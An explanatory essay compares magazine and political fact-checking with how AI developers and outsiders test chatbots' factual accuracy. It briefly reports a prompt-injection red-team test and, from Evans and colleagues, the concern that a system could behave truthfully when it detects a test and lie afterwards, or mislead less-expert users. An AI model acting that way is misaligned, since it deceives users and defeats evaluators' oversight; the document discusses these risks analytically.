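# Internal and external fact-checking as a model for reviewing the factual claims of AI systems

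## Internal and external fact-checking, and what they correspond to in AI

Fact-checking means using evidence to test whether statements are true. Journalism has two forms of it. Magazines check their articles before printing them to keep mistakes from reaching readers, while specialised outlets check what politicians and other public figures have said and publish the results. Both have rough counterparts in artificial intelligence. The companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude test a new system's accuracy before releasing it, and people outside those companies put questions to the released system and publish its errors. The comparison is limited because the two journalistic practices differ in more than one respect, and because checking a chatbot is different from checking an article.

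### The two senses of the word

*Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) uses the term "internal fact-checking" for the older practice, in which a publisher looks for and corrects errors in its own text before publication. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first departments for this in the 1920s. *The New Yorker* still has one, though full-time checkers have become rare, according to a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Budgets have shrunk, and in most newsrooms reporters now check their own stories.

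External fact-checking means publicly reporting on the accuracy of a claim or text already in circulation. A typical example is PolitiFact, a US site that began in 2007 and rates politicians' statements on a scale called the Truth-O-Meter. Graves and Amazeen cite a February 2018 census that found 149 such outlets in 53 countries, more than three times as many as four years earlier.

They also record a looser use of "fact-checking" to mean any verification a reporter does while putting a story together. Journalists switch between these meanings, sometimes without noticing, which is one reason to define them before applying them to another field.

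### Who checks, and when

The terms "internal" and "external" fact-checking describe both who checks a text and when. The publisher does internal fact-checking before the public sees the text (as at *The New Yorker*), and somebody else does external fact-checking afterwards (as at PolitiFact). Other combinations are possible, such as when a magazine with no checking department hires an outside freelancer to check a draft before publication. At a newspaper's corrections desk, insiders deal with mistakes in articles that readers already have. Treating who checks and when as separate questions gives four kinds of check, and AI has an example of each.

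| Who checks | When | In journalism | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Before | A magazine's checking department | The developer's own accuracy tests (pre-release review) |
| In-house | After | A newspaper's corrections desk | The developer's monitoring of live use |
| Outside | Before | A freelance checker hired for one draft | A tester whom the developer invites in |
| Outside | After | A political fact-checker such as PolitiFact | A public test of a released system (post-deployment audit) |

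"Outside" here means separate from whoever made the statement. *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker is part of a newspaper, but it is outside when it checks a senator's speech. Many of the outlets in the 2018 census also belonged to news organisations.

The four positions are not equally common in AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran most of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for its September models in-house, but it also invited external evaluators, whose findings informed the decision to launch. Invited testers do not necessarily check facts. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in untrusted content could hijack the system, while the only test in the card's section on false statements was OpenAI's own.

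The line between checking before release and checking after it is also less clear in AI than in print, because new models follow one another so quickly. OpenAI's factual test for Astra used ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Complaints about released models thus became test material for a later one, as if a magazine's checking department worked from readers' letters about past issues.

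### What the AI terms mean

Developers usually test a model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to what a person types. The public uses a product built on the model, such as an app. The product adds standing instructions and filters, often a search tool, and sometimes a mechanism that passes a question to a different model. Developers also sell access through an API, an interface that lets programmers send questions to a model from their own software.

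Anyone reading a test result needs to know which model was tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what happened in 2026 when Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of outside evaluators' questions before they reached Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions instead, and in the coding app Claude Code the only trace of the switch was an entry in a separate log. Through the API, the same questions produced a refusal. An evaluator who did not search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with another model's answers. Anthropic also released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers, which differ only in their safeguards.

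A factual claim is a statement in an answer that evidence can show to be true or false. Political fact-checkers likewise check only discrete statements of fact and leave opinions alone. In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) point out that one sentence can hold several claims that each need their own check, such as a forecast of rain in New York and none in San Francisco. A sentence can also be ambiguous. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume, so someone has to settle what the sentence claims before marking it right or wrong.

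A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact. The grader is the person or model that decides whether a claim is correct. A model's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on what the grader counts, so the rate means very little to a reader who doesn't know the unit. OpenAI counts whole responses, so a long answer with thirty correct claims and one wrong date fails, just as it would if every claim were invented. If the grader counted individual claims, the same answer would look nearly perfect. Counting claims would also let a developer improve the score by having the system say many obviously true things, as Evans and colleagues observe.

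A model abstains when it says that it does not know or declines to answer. Similarly, a magazine editor can cut a sentence that the checker cannot stand behind. But the editor cuts it after someone has looked for evidence, while a model has to abstain on the spot. Abstention complicates comparisons of accuracy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on questions it had to answer without looking anything up, and so gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, by a margin small enough to be noise. Which model is better for facts depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person who asked.

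Developers publish results of this kind in a system card, the document in which they report their tests of a model at release. A card can run to more than 200 pages, most of them about dangers other than factual error. Magazines publish nothing similar, and Graves and Amazeen note that their checking departments stay mostly invisible to readers except when the process breaks down in a scandal. In-house review of AI is more public, although the developer chooses the tests and writes the report. The error rates also need careful interpretation. OpenAI warns that the rates on its user-flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because it picked those conversations for being hard.

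### A fixed text and a sample of behaviour

The two fields differ most in what people check. An article is a fixed text with a finite number of statements, and in what GIJN calls a "magazine-style" check, the checker verifies every one. Once the article is published, all its readers see the same words, so a mistake found by one outsider is present in the text everyone reads.

A model generates new text for every question, so no complete list of its statements exists, either before release or after it. A checker can only ask it some questions, grade the answers, and infer from that sample how the model behaves in general. Evans and colleagues write that if a model produces a false statement on one input in a thousand, a test needs at least thousands of inputs.

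Suppose that errors occur independently at a rate of one in a thousand. The chance that a test of *n* questions finds no errors is then 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent for 1,000 questions and 5 per cent for 3,000. Even with 3,000 questions, the tester learns little about the rate itself. Three errors in 3,000 answers are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.9 per thousand. For a system with a hundred million conversations a day, that means between about 20,000 and 290,000 faulty conversations daily.

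Grading enough answers is easier than choosing the right questions, because a model can grade thousands of answers. A sample supports conclusions about real use only if it resembles real use, and hardly anyone can predict what people will ask a general-purpose chatbot. Hired testers may not behave like ordinary users. If software plays the user and the system can detect that it differs from a person, the system might be truthful in the test and untruthful afterwards. Evans and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021.

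They raised another concern, which bears on outside checks. A system that adapts to each listener could tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a subject and the truth to those who know most. Experts, who would have caught the error in a newspaper, would never see it. The concern is about future systems that choose their statements to persuade, but a milder version applies to any chatbot, because experts and beginners ask different questions and so get different answers.

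Testing a model before release is therefore closer to vetting a reporter than to checking a story, because the tester wants to know how reliable the model will be on subjects that have not come up yet. A saved answer, however, is a fixed text, and a checker can treat it just as PolitiFact treats a line from a speech. But the checker cannot work out the model's error rate from that one answer.

### Certifying a system, judging a statement

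Evans and colleagues, most of them then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based their proposal on much the same contrast. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard applies regardless of what the system "believes", just as a political fact-checker can show that a figure is wrong without knowing whether the minister believed it. To judge whether a falsehood was negligent, evaluators might compare it with what other AI systems say in a similar situation, because measuring a system against its own abilities would reward companies for releasing weak systems.

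Two institutions would apply the standard. A certifier would examine a system before deployment and certify it only if it was truthful enough. When somebody reported a suspect statement after deployment, an adjudicator would decide whether that statement or the whole system fell short of the standard.

A certifier needs full access to the system before release, and some guarantee that the system the public gets is the one that passed. A magazine can get that guarantee easily, by reading the proofs. An adjudicator needs records of what the system said and in what context, the capacity to handle a great many cases, and some way to punish violations. The certifier has to guess what users will ask. The adjudicator reviews real conversations but, unless it looks for others, sees only those that somebody complains about. Evans and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by searching a new system's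 first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, with the users' consent, even if nobody has reported any.

This scheme divides checks by when they happen and leaves open who does them. Certifiers and adjudicators could be new organisations, existing standards bodies, units inside technology companies, or a decentralised system like Wikipedia. The paper also briefly mentions organisations that probe systems already in use, try to elicit falsehoods, and publish the results, much as consumer protection bodies do with other products. Of everything in the proposal, this is closest to what PolitiFact and outside auditors of chatbots do now.

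### Errors caught, incentives, independence

Three tests help to tell whether a check in any of the four positions is good. One is its catch rate, the share of all existing errors that it finds, which is easy to confuse with the error rate. If a checker finds two mistakes in an article, the article may have had few errors, or the checker may have missed many. A second, more thorough check can settle which. Nobody can find all of a model's errors, so the catch rate of a check on a model can only be measured on a set of answers that someone has already graded by other means.

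Another test is what the checker gains or loses by finding an error. A political fact-checker who shows that a claim is false has a story to publish, while a developer that finds its new model unreliable has a reason to delay a product it wants to sell.

The last is independence, meaning how far the checker can choose what to examine, get the access the work requires, and publish the result without permission from whoever made the text or the model. An outsider may still lack independence. The freelancer with the magazine's draft does not work on its staff, but the editors pay the fee and decide which proposed changes to make.

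## How a publication checks facts before it publishes

A magazine's checker starts once the writer and the editor have agreed on a draft. The writer hands over the draft with the source of each statement noted, often in footnotes, and includes the interview recordings, documents and phone numbers behind the story. GIJN advises writers to organize this material so that someone new to the draft can find the source of any fact in it. The checker then works from the text back to the evidence.

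### One sentence, eight claims

This invented sentence contains at least eight claims, which need different kinds of evidence: "Mayor Ana Ruiz has closed three of Port Ellery's five libraries since 2019, more than any other mayor in the state, to save $2 million a year."

| Claim | Where the checker looks |
|---|---|
| The mayor's name is Ana Ruiz | The city's website, for the spelling too |
| The city had five libraries | The library service's list for 2019 |
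| Three of them have closed | A call to the library service |
| All three closed in 2019 or later | Closure notices |
| The mayor closed them | Council minutes |
| No other mayor in the state has closed as many | Statewide records, if they exist |
| The purpose was to save money | Budget papers, the mayor's office |
| The saving is $2 million a year | The city's accounts |

The checker marks each claim on the draft, reads the writer's source for it, and calls people when the documents are inconclusive. When a statement was doubtful, checkers at the news site The Intercept asked whether they could say with confidence that it was true, whether their evidence would persuade a sceptic, and whether they could imagine counter-evidence turning up that would force a correction.

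Suppose the checker confirms five of the eight claims. The minutes show that the council voted for the closures and the mayor supported them. The $2 million is a forecast, and the writer's only support for the comparison with other mayors is a remark by a union official. The checker reports these problems and proposes rewordings. The writer may object that everyone in town calls them the mayor's closures. The editor decides, and the published sentence might read: "With Mayor Ana Ruiz's support, the council has closed three of Port Ellery's five libraries since 2019, a move it expects to save $2 million a year."

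The editor cut the comparison but could have kept it by adding "according to the union". This fix is easier than it looks, because the checker then has to confirm only that the official said it. Many readers would still take the comparison as fact, though.

A lawyer usually reads the story as well, mainly to check for libel, and then it goes to the copy desk. When there isn't time to check everything, GIJN's priority list starts with statements that disparage somebody and also includes statistics, summaries of research and superlatives. Checkers find that most mistakes, such as a wrong job title or the wrong year for a law, come from writing from memory.

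Graves and Amazeen note that, in practice, magazines have routinely relied on checkers to do original research and fill in details the writer left blank. They also note that the larger truth of a story often depends on characterisation. If the writer had called the mayor reckless, the checker could test the facts behind the word but could not use documents to settle whether it was fair.

### Newspapers, and the decline of the separate checker

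Daily newspapers produce more stories on tighter deadlines, and most have never employed separate checkers. Reporters confirm their own facts, editors question them, and copy editors correct the grammar and check names and dates. Proofreaders went over each page before printing until new publishing systems made them redundant in the 1970s and 1980s.

In the magazine method, a second person checks the story. A newspaper reporter may verify a story just as carefully as a magazine checker would, but the reporter has spent days or weeks on it and has come to believe it. The checker has no stake in how the story turns out and sees the evidence after the argument is complete, when gaps are easier to notice.

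Fewer magazines now pay for that second person. Graves and Amazeen cite an estimate that the major American newsweeklies had about one checker for every three or four correspondents in the 1980s. *Time* and *Newsweek* closed their fact-checking departments in 1996. Many magazines have since moved to a shorter process led by editors or the writers themselves, and they check online stories less thoroughly than print stories, sometimes not at all. At *The Nation*, interns check the facts. Figures for the decline are harder to find than accounts of it, and GIJN doesn't say how many full-time checkers remain.

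A publication's own fact-checker has several advantages over a critic who starts from the published text. The checker has the writer's notes, can phone the sources, sometimes including confidential ones, and can get a sentence changed before anyone reads it. But the checker depends on the writer to supply the notes and on the editor to decide whether the sentence changes. Two well-documented failures show what happens when the writer or the editor lets the checker down.

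### A writer who invented his sources

The German weekly *Der Spiegel* had a checking department of about 80 people, around 50 of whom verified texts. It was far larger than any other publication's in the country, but it missed the fabrications of Claas Relotius. He wrote or contributed to about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website, many of them largely invented, and won some 40 journalism awards over his career. The magazine exposed him in December 2018, and a commission of three people, two of them from its own staff, then investigated. The commission's report was published as *Der Spiegel*'s *Der Fall Relotius* (2019).

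Most of the department worked in specialist groups, so someone who knew the subject checked each text. The section that employed Relotius, which published long narrative reportage, was an exception. One checker, with a half-time colleague, covered all its stories wherever they took place, and he seldom consulted the specialists. The rules for reportage also required less verification of descriptions of places and social settings.

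Relotius made use of this by pointing checkers towards trivial problems and telling them not to bother with other details, which he said he had from the police on the spot. When nobody could confirm something, he said he had seen it himself or read it in a local file.

Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, caught Relotius after the magazine paired them for a story about migrants and a militia on the US border with Mexico. In November 2018 Moreno sent the checker his evidence that parts of the story were false. The checker answered that he was responsible only for normal verification of the text and otherwise had to believe the author. During a trip to the United States, Moreno then tracked down two of the militia's supposed members at his own expense. Both said on camera that they did not know Relotius.

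Lucas Graves, co-author of the study of fact-checking cited above, said in a report carried by *Bangor Daily News* (2018) that checks like *Der Spiegel*'s may find misspellings and inaccuracies but aren't designed to catch deliberate fabrication. That is true, but it doesn't fully excuse the magazine, because its checker also missed many ordinary factual errors that colleagues found when they rechecked Relotius's work. The heads of the checking department conceded that very careful work could have exposed him, had anyone doubted his word. In 2015 a reader found mistakes in one of the stories with a simple Google search and wrote to the editors, but nobody replied.

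The department's reputation also discouraged others from investigating. A team from the magazine's television arm went to Iraq in 2017 and met a boy from one of Relotius's stories. He had a different name and was in a different prison, and the other boy in the story was apparently not his brother. The team did not pursue these discrepancies, partly because they assumed the department had checked the piece.

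In response, *Der Spiegel*'s commission proposed that the checkers pick two stories at random every week. They would ask the author of the first for notes, photographs, recordings and contact details for the people in the story. They would not check the second at all, so that every writer would have to work as if nobody would check their story.

### A checker whom the editors overruled

In November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", Sabrina Rubin Erdely's article about a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. Erdely invented nothing and described the attack as a student, whom the article called Jackie, had recounted it. Just over two weeks later, Erdely told her editor that she had lost confidence in Jackie's account, and the magazine withdrew the story. The police later reported that they had found no substantive basis for the account. At the magazine's request,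 three members of Columbia University's journalism school examined what had gone wrong and published their findings in *Columbia Journalism Review* as *Rolling Stone's investigation*.

The article's fact-checker spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, going over every detail, and found it reassuring that Jackie corrected her on some points. But a call like that can only establish that the article matches what the source says. Checking whether Jackie's account matched events required asking other people.

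The obvious people to ask were three friends who had met Jackie that night, but Erdely had not reached them. The article quoted one of them refusing to take part, but the quotation came only from Jackie. The checker wrote on the draft: "Put this on Jackie? Any way we can confirm with him?" Erdely and her editor, Sean Woods, decided to leave the quotation as it was. All three friends later said they would have talked to Erdely if she had called, and disputed the statements the article attributed to them.

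The checker also relied on Erdely's exchanges with the fraternity, which had received a request for comment that left out the date and details of the allegation. After publication, the fraternity said its records showed it had held no party on that date.

The magazine's process found one of the story's main weaknesses, but the story ran anyway. The checker could have raised it with Coco McPherson, the head of her department, but didn't. McPherson also read the final draft, and said afterwards that editors "above my pay grade" had decided not to contact the friends. Will Dana, the managing editor, had assumed that the checking would resolve any gaps. *Columbia Journalism Review* blames the magazine's methods, not a lack of resources.

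The reviewers could reconstruct all this because the magazine gave them Erdely's records and successive drafts, as *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation* explains. Ordinary critics did not have these documents. The writer Richard Bradley questioned the story early because he found it implausible, but the reviewers call his doubts speculative. A *Washington Post* reporter got further by interviewing people at the university, which the checker could have done before publication.

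### Too little time, and text from a chatbot

Even a good checker working with an honest writer needs enough time. At *Der Spiegel*, reporters could spend weeks on a long piece, while the fact-checking department sometimes had four hours to check it. The commission thought the rush was often unnecessary and a sign of how little some colleagues valued fact-checking. It recommended checking non-urgent stories early in the week.

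After the scandal, the magazine adopted stricter rules, including fuller documentation of reporters' research. In *The Relotius Scandal*, written three years later, Fehrle, the commission's outside member, concedes that a pessimist might say only that faking had become much harder. Chatbots have since made it easy again. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI for a syndicated supplement, and the newspaper said that its newsroom had neither produced nor approved it. That month *Wired* published a story by a supposed freelance called Margaux Blanchard, and soon withdrew it. In August *Wired* described the story as an AI fabrication and admitted that it had not been properly fact-checked. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations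 that an AI tool had made up.

In the first two of these cases, the false material bypassed the checkers. These cases are evidence of what happens when a publication skips the check, but weaker evidence about whether a full magazine-style check would stop such material. It probably would have stopped the reading list, since looking up a book title takes seconds.

### What the surveys measure

The best evidence of how often newspapers publish ordinary errors is a 2005 survey by the journalism researcher Scott Maier. He took stories from 14 American newspapers, sent each one to a person it cited, and asked that person to mark any mistakes. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that 3,287 of the 4,800 stories were returned, and that 48 per cent of those had at least one factual error. The share ranged from 42 per cent at the best newspaper to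 57 per cent at the worst. Misquotation was the most common complaint, in about a fifth of stories, followed by wrong headlines. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl report that the share of stories with errors rises to 61 per cent when subjective errors, such as misleading emphasis, are included.

Errors are counted by story, so a story with one misspelt name counts as much as a wholly false one. The people judging accuracy also appear in the stories themselves. Tillinghast, in *Newspaper Errors*, put their complaints to the reporters concerned, who disputed most of them. Bias can also run the other way, as an older study found that people go easier on reporters they know. Researchers in Ireland avoided both problems by checking 54 newspaper items themselves, and found only 25 free of error. The sample is small, but it suggests that the figure of about half doesn't just reflect complaints from people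 in the stories.

Mitchell Charnley, who invented this way of measuring newspaper accuracy, found errors in 46 per cent of stories as early as 1936. Researchers who say American newspapers are getting worse rely partly on comparing his figure with Maier's 61 per cent, which covers more kinds of error.

None of this shows what share of errors checking catches before publication. Maier counted errors that survived the newspapers' own checking (and the papers corrected fewer than 2 per cent of the flawed stories, according to *Slate*). Suppose a newspaper's published stories contain 100 errors. If its editors removed 10 others before printing, they caught about 9 per cent of the total; if they removed 900, they caught 90 per cent. The survey result would be the same in both cases. The survey also covers only newspapers, so it cannot show whether a separate checker does better.

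The second check of Relotius's work provides the closest thing to a catch rate. Almost all of his texts turned out to be incorrect or entirely false, according to Fehrle, although the department had checked every one that ran in the magazine. The first check therefore caught very few of his inventions. It is unknown how many wrong dates and misspelt names the same department removed from honest reporters' stories.

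## How outside fact-checkers check claims already in circulation

An outside fact-checker cannot change what a speaker has said, and can only publish a second text that tells readers how accurate it was.

### From rumour to rating

In 2022 a claim spread that members of the US Congress had given themselves a 21 per cent pay rise. PolitiFact checked it, and so did Snopes, a site that has investigated online rumours since the 1990s. The two sites agreed on the facts but gave slightly different ratings, according to *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023).

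PolitiFact's staff look for claims to check in news stories, press releases, speeches, advertisements, campaign websites and social media, and readers also send in suggestions. According to Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, PolitiFact chooses among these claims by asking whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it is significant, whether people are likely to repeat it, and whether an ordinary person would wonder if it was true. A claim about politicians secretly enriching themselves, for example, would easily meet these criteria.

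Fact-checkers next contact the speaker. A PolitiFact reporter contacts a politician's office at the start to ask for evidence, and again before publication to share the main findings. When a rumour is anonymous, there is no speaker to contact, and rumours now take up much of fact-checkers' work. *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (Cazzamatta, 2025) examined 860 fact-checks that four European news agencies published in 2022. At Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Spain's EFE, at least 90 per cent dealt with online rumours. The share was lower at the German agency dpa.

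PolitiFact's reporters follow a research checklist. They look at earlier fact-checks, including more than 18,000 of PolitiFact's own, then run a basic web search and a more advanced one, and find experts. In this case, the deciding fact was that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009. But the 2022 spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets, which is probably where the rumour came from.

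Snopes rated the claim False, and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because of the office budgets. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, the PolitiFact writer proposes a rating and a panel of at least three editors settles it. The American Press Institute lists questions the editors ask first, such as whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, and whether the speaker offered evidence.

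Finally, the outlet publishes its reasoning and sources along with the rating. Graves and Amazeen describe the aim as broadly scientific, in that any reasonable observer should be able to repeat the analysis. A reader who thinks office budgets have nothing to do with pay can accept every fact in PolitiFact's article and still prefer Snopes's rating.

A verdict also depends on when it is issued. On 9 April 2021 Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False and noted that Snopes had found it unproven at the time.

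### The code and its assessors

Anyone can set up a website and call it a fact-checker. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), founded in 2015 at the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit in Florida, has a code of principles meant to help the public tell reliable fact-checkers from unreliable ones. Signatories commit themselves to five things:

- non-partisanship and fairness
- openness about their sources
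- openness about their funding and organisation
- openness about their methods
- an honest corrections policy

Outside assessors examine whether an outlet meets these standards. The IFCN assessor who examined Reuters, for instance, noted that it mainly checks claims circulating on digital platforms. The IFCN's European counterpart, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), uses journalism professors, researchers and media consultants who know the media and politics of the country where the applicant works. They assess the applicant's methods, ethics and transparency against a European code.

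The code mostly concerns procedure, so an outlet can name its funders, link to every source, correct its mistakes promptly and still misjudge a claim. Outsiders also know little about how the assessors work. For *Studying the Work of External Assessors Behind Fact-Checking Organizations*, Gehrke and Heinrich (2026) interviewed 16 assessors and advisory board members from the two networks because earlier research had concentrated on the fact-checkers.

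*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the latest count by the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, lists 437 fact-checking projects active on 1 June 2026, in 116 countries and 70 languages. The number peaked at 464 in 2024. During 2025, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped, as several sources of funding shrank. Meta, for example, ended its US fact-checking programme. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column that year after its longtime author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. Much of the research on whether fact-checkers agree with each other compares that column with PolitiFact.

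Most active projects have probably not signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). The 141 organisations that answered an IFCN survey (2026) made up 77.5 per cent of its signatories, which implies a total of about 182. The number of active projects is more than 250 higher, and although the two bodies count somewhat differently, the difference is too small to explain that gap.

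### Why a scorecard is not an error rate

Fact-checkers check only a small part of what politicians say. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 976 fact-checks by state and local outlets in the United States between January 2022 and that November's election, but the outlets left thousands of claims unchecked. Fact-checkers pick claims that are prominent, doubtful and checkable. Confirming an obvious fact helps nobody, and debunking an obscure rumour may spread it, so fact-checkers tend to wait until a falsehood has an audience.

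The trouble starts when someone adds up the verdicts. PolitiFact keeps a scorecard for each politician, and a reader who sees that two thirds of a senator's checked statements were false may conclude that the senator is wrong two thirds of the time. Take two invented senators:

| | Senator A | Senator B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims that are false | 100 | 300 |
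| False claims that fact-checkers pick | 40 | 40 |
| True claims that fact-checkers pick | 20 | 20 |
| Share of checked claims rated false | 67% | 67% |
| Share of all claims that are false | 10% | 30% |

A and B have identical scorecards, although B is wrong three times as often. The odds that a checked claim is false equal the odds that any given claim by the speaker is false, multiplied by *f*/*t*, where *f* is the chance that fact-checkers pick a given false claim and *t* is the chance that they pick a given true one. This ratio is 18 for A and a little under 5 for B. Nobody knows this ratio in practice, so a speaker's error rate can't be worked out from a scorecard.

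The value of *t* varies between outlets. FactCheck.org, another American site, usually stops work on a claim once it appears to be true, so its *t* is close to zero. Lee and colleagues found that 29 per cent of Snopes's fact-checks ended in True or Mostly True, against 11 per cent of PolitiFact's. Snopes covers more than politics and chooses claims largely by reader interest, so the difference may reflect which claims each outlet chooses to check.

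Checking more claims doesn't necessarily show how often a speaker makes false ones. PolitiFact had published 1,300 fact-checks of Donald Trump by 2026, according to iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism organisation. *The Washington Post* tried to log every false or misleading claim of Trump's first term and recorded 30,573. That database contains no true statements, so it cannot show what share of Trump's statements were false.

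Neither a journalist's list of a chatbot's ten strangest answers nor OpenAI's set of user-flagged conversations can show how often the chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

### The dispute over method

Academic critics object to more than how fact-checkers select claims. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions about future events. They attribute both habits to a naive assumption that facts are unambiguous, and that a politician who disagrees with the fact-checker's version must therefore be lying.

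The invented sentence about Mayor Ruiz, which contained eight claims, illustrates the first complaint. A magazine's checker can fix each false claim separately. If an outlet gave the whole sentence one rating, such as Half True, readers would have to work out from the article which claims were true and which were false.

Michelle Amazeen, who later wrote the overview of fact-checking with Graves, replied to the critics in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She argued that they had a selection problem of their own, because they drew examples from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently and then generalised to the whole field. Some of their criticisms rested on anecdotes, with no figures to show how common the faults were. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts, and argued that fact-checking has a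 place as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers does not prove accuracy, because fact-checkers who shared a political bias would also agree. Uscinski also argued that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about the future or about the causes of social and economic events.

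Uscinski is right that two outlets with the same bias could agree and both be wrong. A check by people outside the outlets would help, and Markowitz and colleagues tried a small one. The four of them separately researched ten statements that both PolitiFact and the *Post* had checked, without consulting any published fact-checks. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, three of them agreed, and the fourth thought the statement false but the evidence too ambiguous to say so. They concluded that their results supported the published ones. Ten statements are too few to rule out bias, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the verdicts mostly reflect politics.

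The objection to checking predictions and causal claims is stronger, and studies of agreement between fact-checkers cannot answer it. The best defence is for fact-checkers not to check such claims. Published methods already limit them to discrete statements of fact, so the criticism applies when outlets break their own rules. In *Anatomy of a Fact Check*, Graves (2017) takes a different position from both sides. After observing fact-checkers at work, he argues that their routines amount to a practical way of establishing facts in political argument, even though such argument is full of value judgements.

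### How often two fact-checkers agree

To measure how often two outlets agree, a researcher first has to find claims that both have checked. Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, did this by hand for a study published in 2018. Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 from the *Post*'s Fact Checker, all on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Two people compared the titles and found 77 claims in common, which made up 24 per cent of the *Post*'s checks but under 7 per cent of PolitiFact's. According to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, the two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 and close ratings to another 22.

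An early draft of Lim's study had reported much worse disagreement, with 14 of 70 shared statements receiving "two completely opposite ratings". Headlines followed about fact-checkers who could not agree on what was true. Poynter (2017) checked the figures and found no opposite ratings. Lim had put both scales on five points and then split each into truthful and false sides, with PolitiFact's Half True and the *Post*'s Two Pinocchios on the truthful side. A statement rated Mostly False by PolitiFact and Two Pinocchios by the *Post* was therefore counted as a contradiction, even though the two ratings were next to each other on the scale.

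Amazeen used checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns and treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same. This makes agreement between fact-checkers more likely, because most of the claims they pick are inaccurate to some degree. Lim divided the ratings in the middle of the scale, where the outlets differed most. A grader who marks a chatbot's answers as either right or wrong also has to decide how inaccurate an answer must be to count as wrong, and the error rate will depend on that decision.

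Lee and colleagues replaced the hand-matching with software and compared 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. The program scored each pair of claims by the words they shared, giving more weight to unusual words, and counted a pair as a match if the score reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their *Matching claims appendix* (2023) reports that when the program was tested on Lim's hand-labelled claims, three quarters of the matches it found were real, and it found 69 per cent of the real matches.

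The researchers matched 749 Snopes claims, or 6.4 per cent, with claims PolitiFact had checked. The two sites gave 521 of them the same rating. The researchers read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as Miscaptioned and Satire | 98 |
| The two outlets focused on different things | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
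| Different timing: Unproven at Snopes, False at PolitiFact | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The single contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that anyone caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. The claim being checked was that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated it Mostly True because it took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because it thought the word could mean any American.

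The figure of one contradiction in 749 overstates how closely the outlets agreed. The pay-rise claim is among the 59 differences of focus, but a reader who saw only the two ratings would have learned slightly different things from them. The 57 pairs with different key facts were never the same claim, so they should not count as disagreements. Without them, the outlets gave identical ratings to 521 of 692 claims, or 75 per cent. That figure is approximate because the researchers did not read the pairs with identical ratings, some of which were probably false matches too.

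Another weakness of all these studies is that claims two outlets both chose to check are likely to be prominent and perhaps unusually clear. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this by having three professionals research the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged. Small, politically balanced groups of laypeople, who read only each article's headline and opening, matched the professionals' average rating about as closely as the professionals matched one another. That result would have been unlikely if the professionals had agreed almost perfectly.

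### Clear-cut and borderline claims

Lim found that the outlets agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less often on statements in between. Markowitz and colleagues saw the same pattern in ratings of Trump's statements as president. The *Post* almost always gave its worst rating to statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, meaning ridiculously false, but its ratings of statements that PolitiFact rated Half True were scattered almost at random. Across 109 statements that both rated, the correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

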